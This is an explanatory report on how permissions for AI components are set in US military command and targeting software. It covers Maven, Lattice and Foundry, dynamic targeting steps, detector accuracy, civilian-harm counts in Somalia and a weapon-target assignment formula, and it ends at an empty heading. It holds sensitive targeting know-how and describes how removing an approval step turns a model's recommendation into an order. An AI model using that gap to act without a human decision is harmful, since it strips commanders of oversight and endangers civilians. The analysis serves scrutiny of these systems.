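# Read, recommend and task permissions for AI in all-domain military command software

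## What are read, recommend and task permissions in command software?

Military headquarters use command software to see where forces are, decide what to do and send orders to the units that will carry them out. Current software combines data from satellites, drones, radars, intelligence reports and supply records into one shared picture, a continuously updated display and database of friendly, enemy and civilian objects. "All-domain" software covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together.

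AI components now work throughout this software. One model may search satellite images for missile launchers while a language-model assistant answers a staff officer's questions about them. The software limits what each component can do through permissions. Read permission lets a component view the shared picture, recommend permission lets it present an option to a person who decides, and task permission lets it send an order to a sensor, vehicle, weapon or unit.

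### From detection to damage assessment

American doctrine has two processes for getting from a sighting to a strike. In deliberate targeting, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it, the staff has time to include the target in a plan. They study it, ask the intelligence agencies to check the analysis, confirm that attacking it would be lawful and useful, and rank it against other candidates in a list for the joint force commander to approve. Dynamic targeting is for targets found too late to include in a plan. It compresses the same work into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), known colloquially as the kill chain, which the staff may have only minutes to finish.

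To attack a target such as a truck-mounted missile launcher that has driven out of a shed, someone has to find it, identify it, nominate it, match a weapon to it, approve the attack, give the order and assess the result.

A satellite or drone has to record a launcher, and then somebody has to notice it in the recording. The second step is the bottleneck. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. The figure comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models scan the feeds first and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher.

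Next the staff must identify the object in the box. The Air Force publication divides identification into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then, where possible, the intent behind its actions. Software helps by showing other sensors' data about the same spot on one map and letting an analyst accept or correct the model's label. If the launcher drives under a bridge in the meantime and the sensors lose it, the staff may have to start again.

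Nominating the launcher moves it from the map into a workflow as a candidate target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026 with three mouse clicks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The software then lists aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher, ranks them, and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

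Approval comes before any order. The staff check the strike against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The software routes the request up the chain of command. According to doctrine, the stage that includes these checks and weapon matching may be the longest of the six. The order then goes to whoever operates the chosen weapon. After the strike, sensors scan the spot again, analysts record the damage in the same system, and the launcher may go back on the list for a second strike.

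In practice, these steps can run in parallel and loop back, as the Air Force publication describes, and an armed drone that spots a target itself can complete the find and fix steps almost at once. More recently, software has brought the steps together in a single product. Stanley said that staffs used to spread them over eight or nine systems and move detections from one to the next by hand; Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes him as saying "six, eight, ten". Using separate systems was clumsy, but it also kept the people and programs that could see a target away from the equipment that could order an attack on it, whereas in a single product only a setting separates them.

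### CJADC2 and the systems inside it

The Pentagon calls the effort to connect all this Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the separate services and "combined" to allies. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's AI office describing CJADC2 as "not a single system, but a series of interconnected capabilities". The department has pursued the idea since 2019, and several companies and program offices now build parts of it. Its progress is hard to judge. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and had yet to specify concrete goals and track progress toward them.

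The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command and targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then built MSS on its own platform. The system now includes target management, planning, computer vision and language-model tools, and NATO allies also use it.

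The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to shape MSS as a targeting tool. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors revised the software in 90-day cycles around a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With it, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000, though the comparison is between exercises with practice targets and a real campaign. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published Probasco's study, classes MSS as an AI-enabled decision-support system, meaning software that uses AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". This definition includes acting on information, which goes well beyond what the word "support" suggests.

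Palantir won a five-year contract for MSS worth $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved program with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. MSS had a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September 22. Palantir has said the user base doubles every six months, but by Mazol's figures the last doubling took closer to eight.

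Between those two dates the United States went to war with Iran, in what it called Operation Epic Fury. Stanley told the same conference that MSS had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure counts strikes in a campaign whose staffs used the software, but does not show which of the seven steps the software did for any given strike.

User counts need similar care, because having an account does not mean a person can order a strike. From October 1, 2026, a new license opened MSS to Marines in all the service's commands, including the reserves. The earlier license had covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret-level network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. An anonymous source quoted in *Marine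 Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) said the change gave the Corps "unfettered access", but the official message offers accounts on the networks each person is already authorized to use.

Three systems besides MSS matter here. One is Lattice, the command software of Anduril, a defense company that also builds drones and sensor towers. According to Anduril's *Building with Lattice*, outside programs and machines send data to Lattice and retrieve data from it, mainly through interfaces for entities, tasks and objects. Anduril uses "entity" for anything in the world that matters to an operator and "object" for a stored file.

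The Joint Fires Network has a narrower purpose. In military usage, "fires" means using weapons against a target, usually from a distance. The network gives planners at the combatant commands (the top headquarters for US operations) and below a common set of targeting data and fire tasks. An Air Force-led office took charge of the prototype on October 1, 2025, to turn it into a lasting program (Blumenstein, 2026, *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the network and MSS together.

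Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's own effort, and it works at a lower level, inside divisions. In June 2026 the Army settled on a common data layer for it, with Anduril in the lead. The layer connects Lattice to Palantir's Foundry platform and to software from a third company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions are the first to put it in place. A detection or an order may therefore pass through several companies' products, each with its own permission settings.

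### Five permissions

Read, recommend and task are the main permission levels. A workable description needs two more, one for changing the shared picture and one for changing the rules. A hospital's records system has all five.

| Permission | What its holder can do | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Query the shared picture without changing it | A clerk looks up which bed a patient is in |
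| Publish | Add or change objects in the shared picture, such as a detection or a label | The laboratory adds a blood result to the chart |
| Recommend | Put ranked targets, weapon matches or plans in front of a person who decides | A program proposes a dose for the doctor to sign |
| Task | Send an order that a sensor, vehicle, weapon system or unit will receive as an instruction | An order reaches the infusion pump and the pump starts |
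| Configuration | Change what other users and components may do, including whether an action needs confirmation | An administrator drops the second signature for one class of drugs |

A wrong entry misleads everyone who reads it, as a wrong blood result does in a patient's chart, so publishing carries risk even though it seems less risky than tasking. The 18th Airborne Corps uses an image-search tool named BAS-T. According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, once the tool has processed a satellite pass, its detections appear in MSS for the whole staff in real time, and a false detection would spread just as fast.

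Lattice separates publishing from tasking in its code. Anduril's *API Reference* lists one interface for publishing, monitoring and deleting entities in the common picture, and another for routing tasks. A program uses the first to put a drone on everybody's map and the second to handle the drone's orders. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a task can go to "a service, asset, group, or human", so the same kind of message may reach a robot or a soldier. Each task also records which operator or program created it.

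None of the three main interfaces that Anduril lists is specifically for recommending, which makes sense because a recommendation is only data until somebody acts on it. It stays a recommendation as long as the workflow contains an approval step, where a named person must accept a proposed action before it proceeds. Removing that step and connecting the model's output to the tasking interface gives the model task permission, even though the model and its ranking are unchanged.

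Whoever can make that change holds configuration permission, so the scheme includes this permission even though it involves no direct action on a target. On Palantir's platform, creating a new set of roles requires a special permission that comes with the organization administrator's role, according to Palantir's *Manage roles*. The Marine Corps message describes MSS as government-owned and contractor-operated, so finding out who may change its settings means looking at both a public office and a private company. The public office has become less transparent. It was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a September 2026 executive order required agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", and in late November Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the MSS program. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI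 organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

The scheme of three or five levels is a tool for analysis, and real products divide permissions more finely and along other lines. Palantir's *Security glossary* lists four default roles in Foundry: Owner, Editor, Viewer and Discoverer. An older arrangement for Foundry's data objects, described in Palantir's *Ontology permissions [Legacy]*, split "read" into two permissions, so that a Viewer could see a resource in full while a Discoverer could see only its name and descriptive data.

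Writing splits up as well. Foundry can restrict changes to a menu of predefined actions, and in its guidance on those actions Palantir explains that whoever sets one up may attach side effects to it. One kind of side effect, a webhook, sends an automatic message to another program; it is off by default and needs additional permissions. With a webhook in place, a user who edits a record also sends a message out of the system. Whether that user has published something or tasked something depends on what is listening at the other end. (These documents describe Palantir's general product, and the Pentagon's settings in MSS may differ.)

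Two methods determine who gets which permission. In role-based access control, an administrator assigns each user a role, such as editor or fire-support officer, that carries a fixed set of permissions. This is easy to check but rather blunt, since the fire-support officer has the same permissions on every network and for every region. Attribute-based access control evaluates each request separately. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, in a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define it as testing the attributes of the subject making the request, the object requested, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. Such a rule might let an analyst with a secret clearance relabel vehicles in Europe, but only from a secret network and while assigned to a European command. The subject can be a person or a program. Products often mix the two methods.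 MSS restricts data and changes its screens according to a user's role or clearance level, which Probasco credits with helping NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

### Permission, authority and control

A permission is a software setting. Engagement authority is the power to order an attack on a target. It comes from a commander who has lawfully delegated it, and a software administrator cannot grant it by changing a setting. Control is whether the crew, battery or drone carries out the order in the field. People who write about AI in command systems often confuse the three, partly because when things go well, the software permits the order, the person giving it has the authority to do so, and the unit carries it out.

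A user can have permission in the software without having command authority. Suppose the screen offers an Army rocket battery and a Navy aircraft as options for striking the same launcher. Under the U.S. Air Force publication, the air commander can redirect forces under his or her own operational or tactical control, but the commander who owns any other aircraft should approve a request to redirect it. A user in the air operations center may therefore be able to select an aircraft in the software without having the authority to move it. Conversely, a general with full authority but no MSS account can still give orders by radio.

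An order can also fail after it is sent. Under doctrine, the weapon's operator should receive and understand it. Lattice marks a new task as "sent", and the recipient then reports progress and finally success or failure. An order from someone with both permission and authority will still not be carried out if the link is jammed, or if the crew sees children beside the launcher and holds fire.

Public statements tend to address only one of the three permissions while sounding as if they cover all three. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a line that CSET quotes at the head of a 2026 study. His claim is about authority over what to shoot, so it could be true of a system in which an AI component decides on its own where to send surveillance drones.

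A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration immediately concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East, which the official said was wrong but easy to believe. The video showed one user going from a detection to a chosen weapon in a few clicks. It showed what the software permits, but very little about whose authority the user was acting under.

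## What can an AI component do if it can only see the shared picture?

The abilities of a component with read permission depend on how much the shared picture contains. In 2024 the version of MSS at US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and adds that industry sources put the number significantly higher now. The feeds include drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence and written documents. In December 2025 an Army command for southern Europe and Africa added live news alerts from Dataminr, a commercial service, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

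### From many detections to one track

Each feed produces detections. A detection records that an object, such as a truck, was probably at a certain position at a certain time. If a radar and a drone both detect the same truck, a map that drew both detections would show two trucks. Fusion software works out which detections belong to the same object and combines them into a track, a single record that follows the object as it moves.

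The software first converts every detection to the same clock and coordinates, then decides whether two detections could come from one object. A textbook test compares the distance between them with the sensors' errors. Suppose a radar places a truck 1,000 meters along a road, with a typical error of 30 meters, and a drone places one at 1,040 meters, with a typical error of 10 meters. If both detected the same truck, their readings would typically differ by √(30² + 10²), or about 32 meters. The actual gap of 40 meters is not much larger, so the software merges the detections. It averages the two positions, weighting each by one over the square of its error, which gives the drone nine times the radar's weight. The merged track lies at 1,036 meters with a typical error of 9.5 meters, slightly better than the drone alone.

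This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If one program passes on another's detection as its own, the software counts that detection twice and the track looks more certain than it is.

Labels are harder to average than positions, and Lattice records less about how uncertain they are. According to Anduril's *Entity*, a reference page for programmers, the record for a track can hold an ellipse showing how far off the position may be, a quality score from 0 to 15, a count of sensor hits and the name of the system that supplied the data. The friendly-or-hostile label, which Anduril calls the disposition, has six possible values: unknown, friendly, hostile, suspicious, assumed friendly or neutral. The record has no field for how likely this label is to be wrong. There is also no separate value for civilians, so a family car has to be labeled neutral or unknown. The field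 for the type of object leaves some room for doubt, since Anduril's *Entities overview* includes "possible person" and "possible car" among the types that Lattice recognizes.

Software can hide a truck by wrongly merging it with another, or show one truck as two by failing to merge two sightings of it. In Lattice, an operator can separate tracks that the software has wrongly merged, and the automatic process cannot merge them again, because a human decision overrides an automatic one of the same scope.

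### What strict read permission allows

Palantir's *Tools* describes an object query tool for language-model agents that comes close to a pure read permission. The builder of an agent lists the types of object the agent may look up and can also choose which properties of each type it may see. The agent can filter those objects, count them, inspect them and follow links between them. With access to vehicles and intelligence reports, it could find every launcher seen within 20 kilometers of a certain bridge since midnight, count the sightings by hour, and follow a link from one launcher to the report that first mentioned it. It could not use this tool to look up an aircraft's fuel unless the builder had also listed aircraft. Palantir's stated reason for choosing properties is to save tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, so anyone who wants the list to work as a security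 boundary has to write it with security in mind.

The same menu includes an Action tool, which edits data either automatically or after the user confirms, and a builder can give one agent both tools. So whether an agent is read-only depends on which tools the builder attaches.

An AI component that can only read the shared picture still saves a staff a lot of work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Simple counts of vehicles or people are now largely automatic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. An anonymous official at that agency told Manson that language models speed up targeting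 fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate but cites no test to support it.

MSS can also alert users when a new object appears or when somebody's behavior fits a pattern that may deserve study, according to Sandboxx. Such an alert needs only read permission if it appears on one user's screen and doesn't change the shared picture. It still affects what a small targeting cell examines, because the cell can't examine everything the sensors find. If an assistant reports three launchers in a valley but misses a fourth, the analyst will look at those three and may never look for the fourth.

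Read permission has a second risk, which has nothing to do with wrong answers. MSS shows the locations, capabilities and constraints of friendly forces in the same interface as the targets. A component that can query all of it can find every friendly unit in the picture. It could also combine facts that are harmless separately: tanker aircraft in one place, a delivery of munitions in another, and a canceled training flight may together give away a strike that no single record mentions. An enemy who obtained its answers would not need to send a single order through the system. (An Army memo on uncontrolled data access, discussed in a later section, raises a related worry.)

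### Detectors that write back

The rest of the staff can't use an image detector's output until a program writes it into the shared picture, and that program needs publish permission. This is true even though a detector seems to be the clearest case of a component that only looks. In one example that Palantir published in March 2026, according to CSIS, an outside AI system fed its detections into MSS, where language-model agents could query them. In another, detections from drone sensors went into MSS and then to an agent, which suggested possible next steps. The agents in the first example may have been read-only, but the system that supplied their detections had to write to MSS.

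In Lattice, programs can publish tracks of vehicles, people and animals that cameras have detected, according to Anduril's *Publish entities*. The publisher sets each object's disposition. According to Anduril's *Publish entity*, the publisher can also mark the object as a threat or a high-value target, and "owns" it, so other sources may not edit or delete it directly.

Mistakes in a track usually disappear unless something renews them, because each track must have an expiry time less than 30 days ahead. In Anduril's aircraft example, the program refreshes the track every second and sets it to expire after five minutes.

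Ownership does not fully protect an object from interference. Anduril's *Override entity components* describes how a user or program can override certain fields on an object that somebody else published, including the disposition, type, expiry time and high-value-target flag. In Anduril's example, a surveillance tower publishes a track as unknown and an operator, following standard procedures, changes it to suspect. Lattice leaves the tower's own data unchanged, puts the new value on top and sends it to every node in the network. Each node reapplies it whenever an update arrives. If the tower's software later classified the track as friendly, the override would hide the correction.

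Anduril says that anyone who sets an override asserts that they are "certain of the change", but a program can set one as easily as a person can. For overrides, the documentation does not repeat the track-merging rule that gives people priority over software. When two nodes change the same field at once, Lattice keeps the last write, and it stores only the latest source for each field. If an analyst marked a truck neutral just before a program marked it hostile, the record would show "hostile" and the program's name, with no trace of the analyst's judgment.

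Some published objects are close to instructions. A program can draw zones on the map, including areas that an autonomous vehicle must stay in or keep out of. Another type, the engagement zone, permits an engagement when one entity enters the zone of another. Whether a machine acts on a new zone depends on how its own software treats the map. According to Anduril's *Listen for tasks*, an override can also change an asset's task catalog, the list of jobs it can accept. Zones and overrides are not orders to a vehicle, but they may change what it does or which orders it can receive.

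### How a wrong label travels

A drone's detector might mistake a water tanker parked beside a shed at dusk for a missile launcher and publish a track with that type and the disposition "suspicious". If a radar has picked up the same vehicle, the fusion software merges the two. The merged track then has a precise position and a high quality score, both correct, but its label is wrong.

Another program compares new tracks with the commander's list of high-value targets and sets the flag because launchers are on the list. That evening a read-only assistant writes a summary that counts four launchers in the area when there are three, and an officer copies the number into a briefing. Ranking software, the subject of the next section, then moves the tanker up the list of candidate targets.

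An analyst who checks the tanker at this point finds a drone detection, a radar track, a match with the target list and a line in a briefing. The radar track shows only that something is there, and the other three come from a single image, so the analyst has less independent evidence than the four items appear to provide. No component has sent an order or exceeded its permission.

The scenario is invented, but its steps use functions that real products offer. The best chance to stop the error is when someone reviews the first label. CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for validating AI labels and that MSS makes this quick. In Lattice, their correction would reach every node in the network, just as the mistake did, but it would not reach the briefing. A later section discusses whether the person who approves the strike would notice the error, along with the strike on a school in Minab,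 Iran.

A program with both publish and task permission can shorten the path further. In Anduril's *sample-app-auto-reconnaissance*, a demonstration for developers with simulated objects, a program checks whether a track meets a condition. If it does, the same program labels the track suspicious and creates a task for an asset to investigate it, but only by taking a closer look. One program therefore makes the judgment and sends the order.

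### How often the detectors are right

The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports on US military tests in which Maven's algorithms got roughly 60 percent of identifications right, against roughly 84 percent for analysts who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It does not give the number of images, the kinds of object or the terrain, so it is hard to tell whether the 24-point gap would hold elsewhere.

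A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed launchers from false alarms. Suppose a region contains 10 launchers and 5,000 ordinary trucks, and a detector finds 60 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the trucks for launchers. It will draw boxes around 6 launchers and 50 trucks. It classifies 99 percent of the 5,010 vehicles correctly, yet about nine in ten of its boxes are false alarms. The published figures for Maven do not include this false-alarm share, which is needed to judge what a detector adds to a target list.

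Other figures vary widely. A week into Maven's first combat trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, its algorithm recognized people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson's book reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10, in new terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation that cites the book. Both could be true of much the same software, if it did well where its makers had tuned it and badly elsewhere. They can't be combined with the 2024 figure to show a trend. CSIS writes that by all accounts MSS has improved dramatically since its exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer detection rate.

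A detector that is right 60 percent of the time may also be useful even though human analysts score 84 percent. Analysts never had time to watch all the drone video, so the detector may find launchers they would have missed, provided somebody checks the boxes it draws. The two figures measure the detector and the analysts separately. A better test would compare analysts working with the detector against analysts working without it, on the same images and with the same time limit.

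Even a perfect detector would settle only part of the identification. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the survivor, Barakat, said the men inside were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. In Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander treated it as a threat. None of the accuracy figures above measures the commander's judgment.

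### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes, in partnership with The Intercept. It is one of the few analyses that look for the effects of AI detection in casualty records. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below are from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

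| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so came from strikes being deadlier on average. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so one would expect more strikes if it worked as intended.

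But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

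A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. A similar war without Maven would help, but Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. The Pentagon also has not disclosed which strikes in Somalia used the software, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" on the available evidence. The main finding is that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, contrary to its advocates' claims. That is a fair reading of the counts, but they cannot show that Maven increased civilian harm either.

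Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the counts. The published investigation contains no response from the Pentagon.

US Africa Command, which runs the strikes, has long disputed such figures. In early 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, The Intercept (2020) reported. Yet its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command later raised its total to four deaths, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. Airwars reaches its higher numbers by combining official statements with Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts. Such sources can include false claims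 and can miss deaths in places reporters cannot reach.

Repeating the study on recent strikes would be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The military may also lack records of which strikes used AI. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. To determine this, investigators would need a lasting record of which component published each label and who changed it afterwards. Lattice's object format stores the source of each object, but only the most recent override of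 each field.

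## How does software rank targets and match weapons to them?

Once a detector's label is in the shared picture, other programs can use it to suggest which target to attack first and with which weapon. The order of the options has a large effect, because officers with a few minutes to decide won't study every entry equally (a later section covers how people respond to such lists).

### The target board

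Targets usually reach the list through a board. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-management product, describes a board whose columns are the stages of the targeting process. Users move each target across the columns, from identification to execution and damage assessment. MSS has a similar board. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript and summary of Cameron Stanley's March 2026 talk, lists the columns shown in his demonstration as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete".

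Stanley argued that the software for ranking targets and matching weapons to them mattered more than the detectors. Project Maven started from the belief that troops would win if they had AI, a belief he said his team had rejected. At a Scarlet Dragon exercise, the operations center still used whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, so faster detections did not lead to faster decisions.

The commander's staff do much of the ranking before the day's first detection arrives, by writing a priority list that armies call a high-payoff target list. It names the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan. Target Workbench uses the list to show users what they can add to the board and where to search first. Users will therefore turn quickly to a launcher near the top of the list, and may never add a kind of vehicle that the staff left off.

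As a target moves through columns that represent stages of the process, users attach detections, photographs and documents to it. They can also link it to a moving object's live location. The software logs changes and can require extra approvals for sensitive targets. It also hides columns from users without permission to see them. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". This protects secrets, but an analyst who later doubts a label may not see that the target has already moved to execution.

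The board can also connect to the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and schools. Palantir says the connection gives users a complete picture of what surrounds a target, but doesn't mention that a match would block anything. A warning is a weaker safeguard than a block because a user in a hurry can dismiss it. Both work only if someone has added the building to the list.

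Another warning covers the age of the intelligence. A launcher that can drive at 30 kilometers an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 5 kilometers ten minutes after the last sighting, an area of about 80 square kilometers. After twenty minutes the area is about 310 square kilometers, because doubling the delay quadruples the area. A bunker stays where it is, although the people inside may leave. Someone therefore has to choose a useful time limit for each kind of target.

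Target Workbench accepts several plug-in tools for matching effectors to targets, so two headquarters with the same board, launcher and aircraft could see different weapons at the top of the list if they use different tools. It also records what users choose so that staff can evaluate the process afterwards.

An AI component can also start the process. Heininger (2025) reported in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that, during exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, the Army's 4th Infantry Division trained models to recognize targets in sensor data and nominate them. The commander reviewed the information and decided whether to order a fire mission.

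### How MSS compares weapons

After a target is nominated, MSS shows a ranked list of weapons, which CSIS attributes to a recommendation algorithm. The criteria include time to strike, distance and fuel. According to Flecto's summary, they also include munitions, and users can adjust the criteria. The screen labeled the feature an "AI asset tasking recommender", and the top match was a unit named STRYKER1, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target.

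Neither account gives the formula that combines the criteria. A simple recommender would first remove every aircraft that lacks a suitable weapon or enough fuel. It would then score the rest on each criterion and add up the scores, giving more weight to the most important criteria.

Suppose a jet is 4 minutes away and short of fuel, and a drone is 12 minutes away and can stay for hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the jet scores 1.0 for time and 0.2 for fuel, and the drone scores 0.4 for time and 1.0 for fuel. If time counts for 70 percent of the total and fuel for 30 percent, the jet wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If time counts for 40 percent and fuel for 60 percent, the drone wins by 0.76 to 0.52. Both rankings are reasonable, because the first suits a launcher that is about to leave and the second suits one that the crew should watch for a while before attacking.

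None of the criteria in these accounts measures likely harm to civilians, which staff estimate separately before approval. The top match may therefore be both the fastest option and the one with the largest warhead. If staff reject it, they lose some of the time the recommender saved.

The user's job also affects what the software recommends. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that decision-support software can show an air defender the approaching threats and the units able to intercept them, while showing a logistics planner which units will soon run short of ammunition. Both users draw on the same data, but a battery that looks like the best shooter in one view may appear in the other as about to run out of rockets.

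### The weapon-target assignment problem

Ranking weapons for one target at a time has a flaw: the same weapon may come first for several targets. Operations researchers have a standard way to handle all the targets together, called the weapon-target assignment problem. It asks which assignment of weapons will leave the least target value standing, on average:

Minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i is assigned to target j and 0 if it isn't. Each weapon can be assigned to at most one target.

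The target's chance of surviving one weapon is 1 − pᵢⱼ. If the weapon goes elsewhere, the exponent is 0, so the factor is 1 and doesn't change the product. Multiplying the factors gives the chance that the target survives every weapon sent at it, assuming that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Multiplying that chance by Vⱼ gives the value expected to survive, and the sum adds this over all targets.

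In a simple example, target 1 has a value of 10 and target 2 has a value of 6. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.8 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon B's chances are 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

| Assignment | Left of target 1 | Left of target 2 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 1, B on 2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 5.2 |
| A on 2, B on 1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 4.2 |
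| Both on 1 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Both on 2 | 10.0 | 6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 10.84 |

Weapon A is better against both targets, so a target-by-target ranking would put it first each time. However, sending A at target 2 and B at target 1 leaves only 4.2, compared with 5.2 if A is sent at target 1, the more valuable target. This is because B is fairly good against target 1 and poor against target 2.

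If the value of target 2 drops from 6 to 2, the swap leaves 3.4, the obvious pairing leaves 2.4, and sending both weapons at target 1 leaves 2.3, so it is now best to leave target 2 alone. In this example, the swap is best when target 2 is worth more than 4, the obvious pairing is best between about 2.3 and 4, and sending both weapons at target 1 is best below that. The weapons and targets stay the same throughout, so whoever sets the values can change which assignment is best.

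A detection error can also affect how the formula assigns weapons. If a detector labels a water tanker as a launcher, the formula gives the tanker a launcher's value and may assign it a weapon that would otherwise have gone to a real target.

The best assignment also depends on the kill probabilities. With the original values, the swap is best only if B has at least a 0.6 chance against target 1. If the true figure is 0.55, the swap leaves 5.7 and the obvious pairing is better. An error of 0.15 is easy to make with a new weapon or a target that nobody has attacked before.

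In this basic form, the formula also gives no reason to hold a weapon back. Firing an extra weapon can't raise the expected surviving value, and the formula has no term for the missile's price, later need for it or harm to people near the target. A designer can add penalties for these. In the version where target 2 is worth 2, weapon B improves the result by at most 0.7, so if firing B carried a penalty of 1, the best plan would be to fire A at target 1 and keep B.

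Large cases are hard to solve exactly. If every weapon fires, two weapons and two targets allow four assignments, while twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, though practical methods often come close to the best answer. MSS may use a different formula, but any program that divides weapons among targets needs some measure of each target's value, even if its users never see it.

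### What language models add

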